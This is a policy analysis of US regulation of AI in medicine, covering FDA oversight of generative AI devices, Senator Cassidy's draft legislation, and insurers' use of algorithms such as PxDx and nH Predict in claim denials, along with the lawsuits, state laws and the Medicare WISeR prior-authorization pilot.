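The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that they came from patients, providers and device companies. One of the main disputes was who should be responsible when a device goes wrong.

Provider groups want developers to bear the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported their argument that the companies making these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Their case is strong when the fault lies in the model, because a doctor can't inspect the training data and may not know that the model has changed. It is weaker if a hospital uses the device on patients it was not designed for or ignores the developer's warnings. Four days after the article appeared, ONC published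 HTI-5, which will leave hospitals with less information for judging some of these tools.

The FDA largely agrees with the providers about monitoring and would make it the manufacturer's job. But MedTech Dive noted that the agency also sees possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and payers. The manufacturer would need their help, because the hospital usually holds the records that show whether the device's advice was right.

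Device makers had responded to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI. Their trade group MDMA argued that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may be low-risk enough to need no monitoring after release, while models that keep learning may need special controls. Olympus wanted to rely on companies' existing quality systems. Hospitals and medical groups replied that monitoring was necessary and that manufacturers should do it, Healthcare Dive reported. MDMA's distinction overlooks that a locked model can still lose accuracy over time. It is also hard to apply to generative products, because a supplier may update the underlying model while the device maker leaves its own software unchanged.

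In earlier comments covered by 24x7, the American Hospital Association complained that the 510(k) process limits how many uses a company can seek permission for at once, which may slow adoption and raise costs. It suggested that the FDA could streamline clearance for manufacturers in return for detailed monitoring plans. The FDA is now considering a similar exchange, which suits hospitals as long as the manufacturer does the monitoring.

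The American Medical Association also called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting innovation. Nearly everyone in the debate, including the FDA, accepts that principle, so it does little to settle who should pay for a mistake.

The Chamber's proposal for measuring risk could shift some responsibility back to doctors. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews a device's answers before anyone acts on them. If a doctor does this, the device would rank as less risky and might need less evidence. But if the doctor missed an error, the developer could argue that catching it was the doctor's job. The FDA would need evidence that doctors catch the device's mistakes under normal working conditions, when they may have dozens of answers to check.

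Even a clear FDA policy would not fully answer Cassidy's 2023 question about who should be liable. The agency can require a manufacturer to monitor its product and correct faults, but state courts generally decide whether an injured patient can recover money from the doctor, the hospital or the developer.

### Cassidy's committee in the same months

A month after the January guidance, the Senate HELP Committee's report *Patients and Families First* still urged the FDA to respect the limits in the statute. The FDA had moved toward the committee's position with its concession on software that gives a single recommendation, but it still considered such software legally a device.

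The FDA's August paper makes the report's concern about a flood of software updates more pressing. One update to a popular foundation model could alter dozens of medical devices on the same day, and their makers might all need to retest them at once.

Keane appeared before the committee on March 5, after ONC had proposed ending the model cards but before it made its final decision. At that hearing, Cassidy asked about the use of a rural practice's data, a risk the cards did not address. Hospitals could use the cards to learn about the data behind a tool they were considering, but the cards gave doctors no say over whether a company could use their practice's records to build new tools.

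Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097), which was on the committee's July 30 agenda, would extend federal privacy protection to health information that smartwatches and apps collect. Such a law could limit what a company does with the symptoms someone types into an app, but it would not require the company to show that the app's medical advice is correct.

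## November 2026: what Cassidy's draft would change

No text of Cassidy's reported draft had become public by early December 2026, so its definitions and deadlines are unknown, as is whether it covers liability, transparency, privacy, monitoring or state law.

The Senate HELP Committee's February report is a poor substitute for the draft, because its AI section mostly covers companies that use AI to develop medical products, not hospitals that use it on patients. But the law the draft would amend is public, and it shows which choices would matter most.

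### Three products under current law

| | Stroke-detection software | Language model that recommends treatment inside a health record | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | A device, because it analyzes medical images | Exempt only if it meets all four Cures Act conditions | A device if its maker offers it for diagnosis or treatment |
| ONC | No role if the hospital buys it separately | Disclosure duties until December 28, 2026, if a certified record vendor supplies it | Generally no role |
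| Medicare | Usually no separate payment for admitted patients | No separate payment | Generally no payment, apart from some mental health apps and programs such as ACCESS |
| Open question about the draft | How the FDA would review updates | Whether more of these tools would be exempt | Whether the maker's stated purpose would still decide |

The stroke program is the easiest to assign, since nobody in this debate seriously disputes that the FDA should oversee it. The draft's provisions on updates and payment would matter more to the program's developer than those dividing oversight.

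The language model is harder to classify because it may be a device for one patient and exempt for the next. If it reads the record of someone with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and lists three suitable drugs, with the guideline that supports each, it could qualify for the exemption because the doctor has options and time to check them. If it recommends a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, it fails the FDA's test because the decision is urgent. The Cures Act deals with this by exempting software functions instead of whole products. If Cassidy's draft assigned each product to a single agency, it would need another way to handle a model that performs both functions.

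The exemption also requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost anything it recommends, and the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. The doctor can still look up the guideline and check whether it fits the patient. Congress did not specify in 2016 whether "basis" means the medical evidence for a recommendation or the workings of the software. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to explain both. A definition that required only the evidence would exempt many more language models.

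The chatbot can't use this exemption, which covers only software that advises health professionals. The chatbot's regulatory status depends largely on its maker's stated purpose, regardless of the answers it gives. Congress could base that status on how people use a product instead, but the FDA would then be responsible for some of the most widely used software in the world. That would be a surprising proposal from Cassidy, who has spent years criticizing the agency for claiming too much authority.

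### What a division of oversight would leave open

Cassidy could give ONC responsibility for software that the FDA does not review. This would have little effect unless Congress also extended the office's authority beyond certified record systems and gave it requirements to enforce, now that the model cards are ending.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* lists CMS and the Office for Civil Rights alongside the FDA and ONC as parts of the health department that write rules affecting AI. The Office for Civil Rights enforces the federal health privacy law and the rule against discrimination in health care. A bill that dealt only with the FDA and ONC would leave a hospital's duties under those rules unchanged.

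Deciding which agency is in charge also doesn't determine how well a product must work. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95, 80 or 70 percent accurate, and said that nobody knows. Accuracy alone isn't an adequate standard, because if 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, an alarm that never sounds is 95 percent accurate. Congress would do better to have the FDA set standards for missed cases and false alarms for each type of product than to write one number into law.

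Anything the draft left to the agencies could change with the administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) describes a general shift from reducing risk under President Biden to rapid development and adoption under President Trump. Such a shift can affect hospitals quickly. The AI model card, for example, will have lasted just under two years. Still, agencies need some discretion because the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer at Manatt, told Horowitz that the FDA may eventually take a larger role in generative AI, but it is too early to know what the rules will be.

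### Rolling FDA reviews

A major update currently needs a new FDA submission unless an authorized change control plan covers it. It is unclear whether Cassidy's rolling review would change this or would only let a company submit its first application in parts.

The February report contains a slight hint that Cassidy means an application filed in parts. It praised the FDA's cancer center as a model and mentioned the center's Real-Time Oncology Review, in which staff start examining trial data before the company has filed a complete application. But that program is for drugs, which do not change every few months as AI software can.

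If the FDA reviewed later versions continuously, the effect on patients would depend largely on whether companies could release updates before the agency ruled on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stroke-detection program analyzes scans from 200 stroke patients a day across all its hospitals, and an update raises the share of strokes it catches from 90 to 95 percent, or ten more a day. If hospitals had to wait 112 days for the update, which is the FDA's goal for average total time on a 510(k), the old version would miss 1,120 strokes that the new one would have caught.

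Now suppose the update is faulty and catches only 85 percent. If the developer can release it immediately, the program will miss ten more strokes a day until someone notices the fault. That comes to 300 strokes if it takes 30 days, and 3,650 if it takes a year. Radiologists would catch some of these in both cases.

Whether it is better to release updates before FDA review depends on how quickly faults are found, assuming that a good update helps as much as a bad one harms and that review would stop every bad one. If faults take 30 days to find, releasing updates before review does less harm than waiting unless more than 79 percent of them are bad. If faults take a year to find, that threshold falls to about 23 percent. Faster release is therefore much easier to defend if the developer must monitor results closely and can quickly restore the old version. Most companies now have no such duty,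 so a rolling review that did not create one would leave patients exposed to bad updates for longer.

Injury reports and recalls are a weak safeguard here, because a missed stroke is hard to trace to the software. Congress could instead require a developer to withdraw an update automatically if the update's performance fell below an agreed level. The bill would then need to specify who pays to collect the hospital results that would reveal the drop.

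The FDA's capacity is another constraint. If each of the 1,614 entries on the agency's AI device list had a new version every three months, the FDA would face 6,456 reviews a year, nearly three times the number of high-risk device supplements it approved in 2025. To keep up, it would have to hire many more reviewers, make most reviews very brief, or look closely at only the riskiest updates.

Consistency among FDA reviewers would also matter more. Companies complained to the committee of a "reviewer lottery", in which the outcome depends on which staff handle an application. A developer that deals with the agency four times a year would face this problem more often than one that applies once. Since 1997, Congress has required the FDA to regulate devices in the "least burdensome" way, which means asking for the minimum information needed to answer a regulatory question. A rolling process would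 raise the question of what that minimum is for an update, which the existing rule does not answer.

### The reimbursement pathway

No law now guarantees that Medicare or a private insurer will pay for an AI tool once the FDA has cleared it. It is unclear which payers Cassidy's pathway would bind, how long payment would last and what evidence it would require. The Senate Finance Committee mainly oversees Medicare, while the HELP Committee handles much of the law on private insurance. A pathway could set Medicare rates, require private insurers to cover certain tools, or only require the health department to develop a plan. These options would have very different effects on hospitals and federal spending.

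The choice of eligible products could also work against the rest of the draft. *A Path for AI ROI?* (Wicklund, 2025) presented the Health Tech Investment Act as a response to AI's lack of a clear financial return. The act would pay only for services that use FDA-cleared or approved devices. If Cassidy used the same test while exempting more decision support from FDA review, the newly exempt products would become ineligible for payment under the pathway.

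Some developers might then want the FDA to regulate them. The maker of the language model now has a reason to keep its advice general enough that the software doesn't count as a device. If clearance led to a payment of several hundred dollars for each use, the company might make the advice more specific and apply for a 510(k). Cassidy could avoid this by letting exempt software qualify for payment too, but Medicare would then need its own way to check that the software works.

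Rolling reviews would complicate payment further. Medicare pays for a service under a billing code, and the code usually stays the same when the software changes. A contractor might agree to cover a program based on a study of its first version when hospitals are already using the ninth, which may be better but wasn't tested in that study. The pathway would need a rule for when an update requires new evidence for payment, or Medicare could keep paying for a product that no longer performs as it did in the study.

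### Liability, privacy and state law

Cassidy returned to liability at the March 2026 hearing, asking, "Who's liable?" Keane answered by pointing to the health department's request for information on clinical AI, Nextgov reported.

The draft could affect liability even without a clause on it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits claiming that a device with premarket approval was unsafe, because the FDA had imposed requirements specific to that device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed patients to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices take that route, so their makers generally can't rely on *Riegel*. If the FDA set detailed requirements for every version under a rolling review, developers could argue that *Riegel* now applied to them. Injured patients might then have to sue the doctor or hospital instead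 of the developer. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that lawsuits against developers may go ahead.

Cassidy already has a separate bill on health data from apps and smartwatches, so the draft doesn't have to deal with privacy. But developers required to monitor their products would need patients' results, which would raise Cassidy's question about who may profit from a rural practice's data. A bill that required companies to collect this data could also limit what else they do with it.

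State law is a bigger uncertainty. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner. Anderson told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next one to two years. A single federal standard would be cheaper for companies that sell nationwide, but it could remove state protections that have no federal equivalent, such as rules on chatbots that are not medical devices.

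A pilot in Utah shows how hard it would be to write such a standard. The company Doctronic uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a licensed practitioner authorizes every request. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program because it believed renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. A renewal can look routine even when a recent lab result means the dose should change. But some patients wait a long time to see a clinician just to continue a drug they have taken for years.

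The board was concerned with whether software may do part of a doctor's job, which states have traditionally decided through licensing laws. The FDA decides whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. The two questions overlap once software can prescribe. If Congress passed a broadly worded law overriding state laws on AI health products, a court might have to decide whether Utah could still stop a program like Doctronic's.

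Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* describes a national AI policy framework that supports regulation by sector-specific agencies, including the FDA, CMS and ONC. Manatt saw nothing in the framework to suggest that states would slow down in areas they have traditionally regulated. Cassidy has also favored relying on existing health agencies since 2023, but that alone does not show whether his draft would override state law.

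## From 2019: AI in insurers' denials, and the rules that already limit it

Neither the FDA nor ONC oversees the software insurers use to review claims. The best-known dispute over this software goes back to 2019, when UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth, a company with a tool that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. Insurers say doctors make every medical denial, but critics say the doctor's role can be a formality.

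### How a request moves through an insurer

An insurer can review care before, during or after treatment. Before treatment, it decides whether to grant prior authorization. During a stay in a nursing facility, it periodically decides whether to keep paying, which is called continued-stay review. After treatment, it decides whether to pay the claim. A patient who is refused prior authorization may never get the treatment, while one whose claim is rejected has already been treated but may get the bill.

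The first checks are clerical. Software confirms that the patient has a current policy, that the plan covers the service and that the billing codes are valid. If a request fails these checks, the software can reject it without involving a doctor.

The insurer then considers whether this patient needs the service. Software can approve a request that plainly meets the insurer's criteria, and a nurse or other clinician usually reviews the rest. If that clinician can't approve a request, it goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer and can issue a medical-necessity denial. The patient can appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer.

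Software can affect the outcome at any of these points without formally deciding anything. It might flag requests, recommend denials, suggest when someone should next check whether a patient still needs care, or batch denials for a doctor to sign.

### Cigna's PxDx

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, traced the refusal to a system called PxDx, which checks whether Cigna's list pairs the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If it does not, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director to reject. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records.

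Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and regulators told the reporters they expected the doctor to examine the patient's records.

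The figures are strong evidence that nobody considered these patients individually. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong, because a doctor who had read the files might have rejected some of the same claims.

They are also weak evidence about AI. Cigna has described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that it uses only after treatment, and its reply to a class action denied that PxDx was an algorithm (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, because it sorts claims by fixed rules, but matching codes against a list does not require software that learns from data. A law that restricted only AI might therefore not cover the best-documented case of mass denials.

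In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the class action plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that two plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. In March 2025 the court dismissed the main legal claims of those two plaintiffs and a third, along with all the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits.

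The judge let other plaintiffs pursue claims against Cigna for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the ruling depended on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides asked for more time to gather evidence in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

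### How nH Predict is tied to coverage

NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, is closer to what most people mean by AI. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a former Cigna executive, now campaigns against the industry's practices.

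UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the tool, nH Predict. NaviHealth began reviewing nursing care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who decide from the patient's records and Medicare's criteria. The company says that the directors do not rely on nH Predict, and that the tool helps families and nursing facilities prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

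But according to the filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next continued-stay review, although they can choose a different date. Coverage can end at that review, so a low prediction can give the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying, even if the medical director never sees the prediction.

Potter, drawing on reporting by the news site STAT, describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 16-day stay is less than four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. Even so, it would give a coordinator a reason to refer a borderline case for possible denial instead of approving a few more days.

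Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Its spokesperson called nH Predict "a guide" for telling caregivers what help a patient may need, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't address the concern about review dates and staff targets.

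### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, along with other members or their families, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admitted that Lokken's records showed the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it rejected the central allegations.

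In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke this promise.

The case may therefore settle who or what made the decisions, but not whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. The plaintiffs' claim for damages reflects this. One theory in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians but did not provide it.

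The plaintiffs have won access to much of the evidence they wanted. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose evaluation and discipline records for the staff who make recommendations about nursing care, which could show how any targets worked. It can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. Outsiders may learn what naviHealth wanted from nH Predict without being able to test its accuracy.

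As of September 2026 the case was still in this evidence-gathering stage, and the court had not certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for requesting certification and called for the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Both dates may slip, because Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose extensions of the other deadlines, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1.

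Elkins also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defense could defeat the claim that members overpaid, but the judge did not rule on its merits.

### The 2024 Senate report

In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on denials by the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. The report covered post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving the hospital. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022.

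The Minnesota court cited the report in its March 2026 order, noting that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court was explaining why the plaintiffs should see documents from before and after the change. It did not find that the tool caused the increase.

The denial rate could also have risen for other reasons. NaviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as its software, and stricter reviewers could have raised the rate without an algorithm. Many insurers also relaxed prior authorization in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the first figure may be unusually low. The Senate's totals also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. The court accepted that statement because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it.

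UnitedHealth's account does not rule out that the tool had some effect. The company says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. It also says its coordinators have not used the tool for "any aspect" of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then, when the denial rate was rising.

A good test would compare similar patients' cases with and without the tool, but no such comparison is public. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told a House hearing in September 2025 that there was no public information on how AI affects prior authorization decisions, according to AMCP's *House Energy & Commerce Health Subcommittee Holds Hearing on A.I. in Healthcare* (2025). The evidence that Medicare Advantage plans deny a lot of care is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI makes them deny more.

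### What appeals can and can't show

According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, almost two per member. They denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

Appealed denials are not a fair sample of all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a determined doctor or a relative who can handle the paperwork. About 384,000 denials led to an appeal, and at least 307,000 of those appeals, or over 80 percent, succeeded. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 2.8 million denials on appeal. The share of all denials that were wrong could be about 10 percent if every one of those was right, or over 80 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

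A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it later. But some patients give up when they should have won. A low appeal rate may mean that patients accept the decision, or that they are too ill to fight it.

The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same flaw in a more extreme form. Potter explains that it comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials might be right or wrong. The 90 percent figure also measures the insurer's denials, not the tool's predictions, which could be accurate even if the insurer misused them.

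Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids most of these problems. The health department's inspector general reviewed such a sample from large Medicare Advantage insurers, covering one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. This is a much better measure of wrongful denial than any appeal statistic, though it is old. It also can't show the effect of nH Predict at UnitedHealthcare, because naviHealth did not start work there until July 2019.

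### What the existing rules forbid

CMS allows Medicare Advantage plans to use AI in their decisions. But a rule it issued in April 2023, which applied to coverage from January 2024, requires plans to base medical-necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it.

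In a February 2024 memo to insurers, CMS applied the rule to the use of software very like nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone and must check the patient's actual condition. UnitedHealth's process would comply as the company describes it, but not as the plaintiffs allege it works. The rule took effect too late to apply to Lokken, who was denied coverage in 2022.

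California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software.

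Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025. Manatt Health counted 45 state bills on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and six had become law by about mid-year. Four of the new laws, in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota, bar insurers from relying solely on AI to deny care without human review.

| Rule | Plans covered | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| CMS rule, from January 2024 | Medicare Advantage | Denying care without considering the individual patient, or without review by a suitable professional |
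| California's SB 1120, from January 2025 | Plans under state regulation | Letting software deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds |
| Texas law, from September 2025 | Plans under state regulation | Letting an automated system make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Minnesota (August 2026), Alabama (October 2026), Colorado and Georgia (January 2027) | Plans under state regulation | Denying care solely by AI, without human review |
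| Labor Department rules | Plans that employers fund themselves | Deciding an appeal that involves medical judgment without consulting a health professional |

The 2026 laws in Alabama, Minnesota and Utah also require insurers to tell members that they use AI in these reviews, and those in Colorado and Minnesota require reports to the state. A general notice would help a patient such as Lokken know what to ask about on appeal, but it would not show whether AI had influenced that patient's own denial.

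Indiana and Illinois addressed a different practice, downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Starting in 2028, Illinois will bar insurers from using AI to downcode claims. Downcoding usually happens after the patient has received care, so the main loser is the doctor or hospital.

State laws leave out many of the people in these disputes. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans' coverage decisions, so SB 1120 would not protect a Californian in Lokken's position. States also have little power over plans that employers fund themselves, even when a company such as Cigna runs the plan. For those plans, the Labor Department's rules require a health professional's advice on appeal but not before the first denial.

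### Whether a human review is a real one

Insurers mainly answer their critics by saying that people make the decisions. Andrew Toy, who runs the Medicare Advantage insurer Clover Health, told the September 2025 hearing that his company did not use AI in prior authorization decisions but that others did. He thought AI could speed up decisions but should never be used to deny care. UnitedHealth adds that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that CMS expects plans to review care for that purpose. Mello criticized prior authorization but agreed that it is necessary to control costs.

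Mello also warned the hearing that having a person involved does not remove the need for other oversight. For example, Cigna's records show that a doctor approved every PxDx denial, so an insurer with a similar system could argue that it had not denied care "solely" by AI. That argument would be much weaker under California's law, because a doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

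A reviewer can also spend several minutes on a case and still defer to the software, particularly if disagreeing means extra work or a missed target. Regulators could check for this by tracking how long reviewers take and how often they overrule a recommendation to deny. Neither CMS's rule nor SB 1120 sets a minimum review time or a minimum rate of overruling.

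## 2026: Medicare's review pilot and the House bills on AI denials

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began testing it in six states through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to help review requests. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wrote a bill to stop the pilot and later one to restrict private insurers.

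### How WISeR works

The states are Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The companies began accepting requests on January 5 for services from January 15 onward, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS plans to run the pilot through 2031.

CMS chose services it considers especially vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse. They include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The list also includes steroid injections for back pain and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The pilot excludes emergency care and services for which a long delay would put patients at substantial risk, HFMA reported.

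A different for-profit company handles each state, and Virtix Health handles Washington. A doctor there who wants to give a patient a steroid injection can ask for approval first, or give the injection and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. CMS therefore describes the pilot as voluntary. A background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) called it "effectively mandatory", which is fair, since a doctor can choose the kind of review but can't avoid review. A doctor who treats first also risks not being paid.

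The company checks each request against Medicare's coverage policies. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". Software could approve a simple request without a clinician, since the requirement covers only refusals. CMS may later give doctors with a good record a "gold card" that exempts them from the full process, according to answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

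The companies' pay is the most disputed part of the design. The National Law Review noted that they earn only a percentage of what Medicare saves through their reviews. The American Hospital Association put their share at 10 to 20 percent and told CMS that this created "a perverse incentive to deny care".

CMS relies on audits to counter that incentive. It can withhold payment from a company that makes inaccurate decisions, or remove it from the pilot. Whether this is enough depends on how often CMS checks. In a hypothetical case, a company that keeps 15 percent of the savings would earn $750 by wrongly refusing a $5,000 procedure. If CMS audited one refusal in 20, the penalty for each wrongful refusal it found would have to be at least $15,000 to cancel the expected gain. CMS could get the same effect with fewer audits if one bad audit result cost the company a large part of its total payment.

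### Delays and denials

The best evidence against WISeR is about delays. CMS has told the companies to answer within 72 hours, but internal status reports obtained by EFF, a digital rights group, show that the companies missed the deadline for a significant number of requests in the first few months. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

Doctors in the University of Washington's medical system were waiting 15 to 20 days on average, and nearly 100 of their patients were waiting for steroid injections, Healthcare Dive reported. CMS replied that some requests take longer because they pass through one of Medicare's regional contractors. Some of the problems are basic administrative ones. A report from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, found that Virtix lets only the employee who submitted a request see updates on it, so the request can stall when that person is away.

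Hospital leaders in Washington also warned that some patients were turning to opioids while they waited, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*. That would be a serious harm in a program meant partly to protect patients from unsafe care, but the warning did not include the number of patients affected.

There is less evidence on denials. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38). If this was the review CMS requires before a refusal, it worked as intended and prevented many denials, but if it happened only after a refusal, many patients were refused services that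 a physician later approved.

WISeR's approval rates are not quite comparable to those in Medicare Advantage, which often exceed 90 percent. CMS picked services for WISeR that it thought doctors overuse, so one would expect a lower approval rate even if every decision were right. The Texas figures also cover one state for a short period.

Washington hospitals told their state association that denials were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons. CMS said it had no evidence of inappropriate denials. Neither is neutral, because hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay and CMS designed the pilot. An independent review of a random sample of denials would be much more informative than either account.

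None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. A company with too few staff and a poor website could cause the same delays without AI.

### The attempts to stop the pilot

Landsman and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act (H.R. 6361) on December 2, 2025. The title is misleading because the bill would stop WISeR and prevent CMS from testing prior authorization in traditional Medicare through similar models, whether or not they use AI.

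A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in January. In *Testimony*, Lipschutz (2026) supported the bill on behalf of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit law organization that represents Medicare patients. AFSCME's *HR6361 Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act*, a flyer from the public employees' union, argued that traditional Medicare has long spared patients the barriers common in private plans.

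On May 20, 2026, Senate Democrats tried a faster route by introducing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats could use this route because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, had determined that the Act applied to WISeR.

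The House acted first and took a different approach, with its Appropriations Committee voting unanimously on June 9 to block the pilot's funding (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Republicans hold the majority on that committee, so opposition to WISeR was bipartisan. But the provision could take effect only if both chambers kept it in a final spending law.

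Thirty-one House Democrats then wrote to CMS on June 22, in a letter published by Congresswoman Suzan DelBene (2026). They asked for data by July 15 on the numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals, the share of refusals that doctors appealed and won, and the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually paid for. The last figure would be particularly useful, because a refusal that ends in payment saves Medicare no money and makes the patient wait. The lawmakers also reported that doctors had waited up to 90 minutes on the phone to discuss a refusal with a reviewer.

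On July 16, the day after the Democrats' deadline, the Senate defeated the repeal resolution along party lines. The outcome may have differed from the House committee's partly because Congress can withhold money for a year and then reconsider, while a successful repeal would have barred CMS from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allowed it. Repeal would also have needed the House's approval and President Trump's signature.

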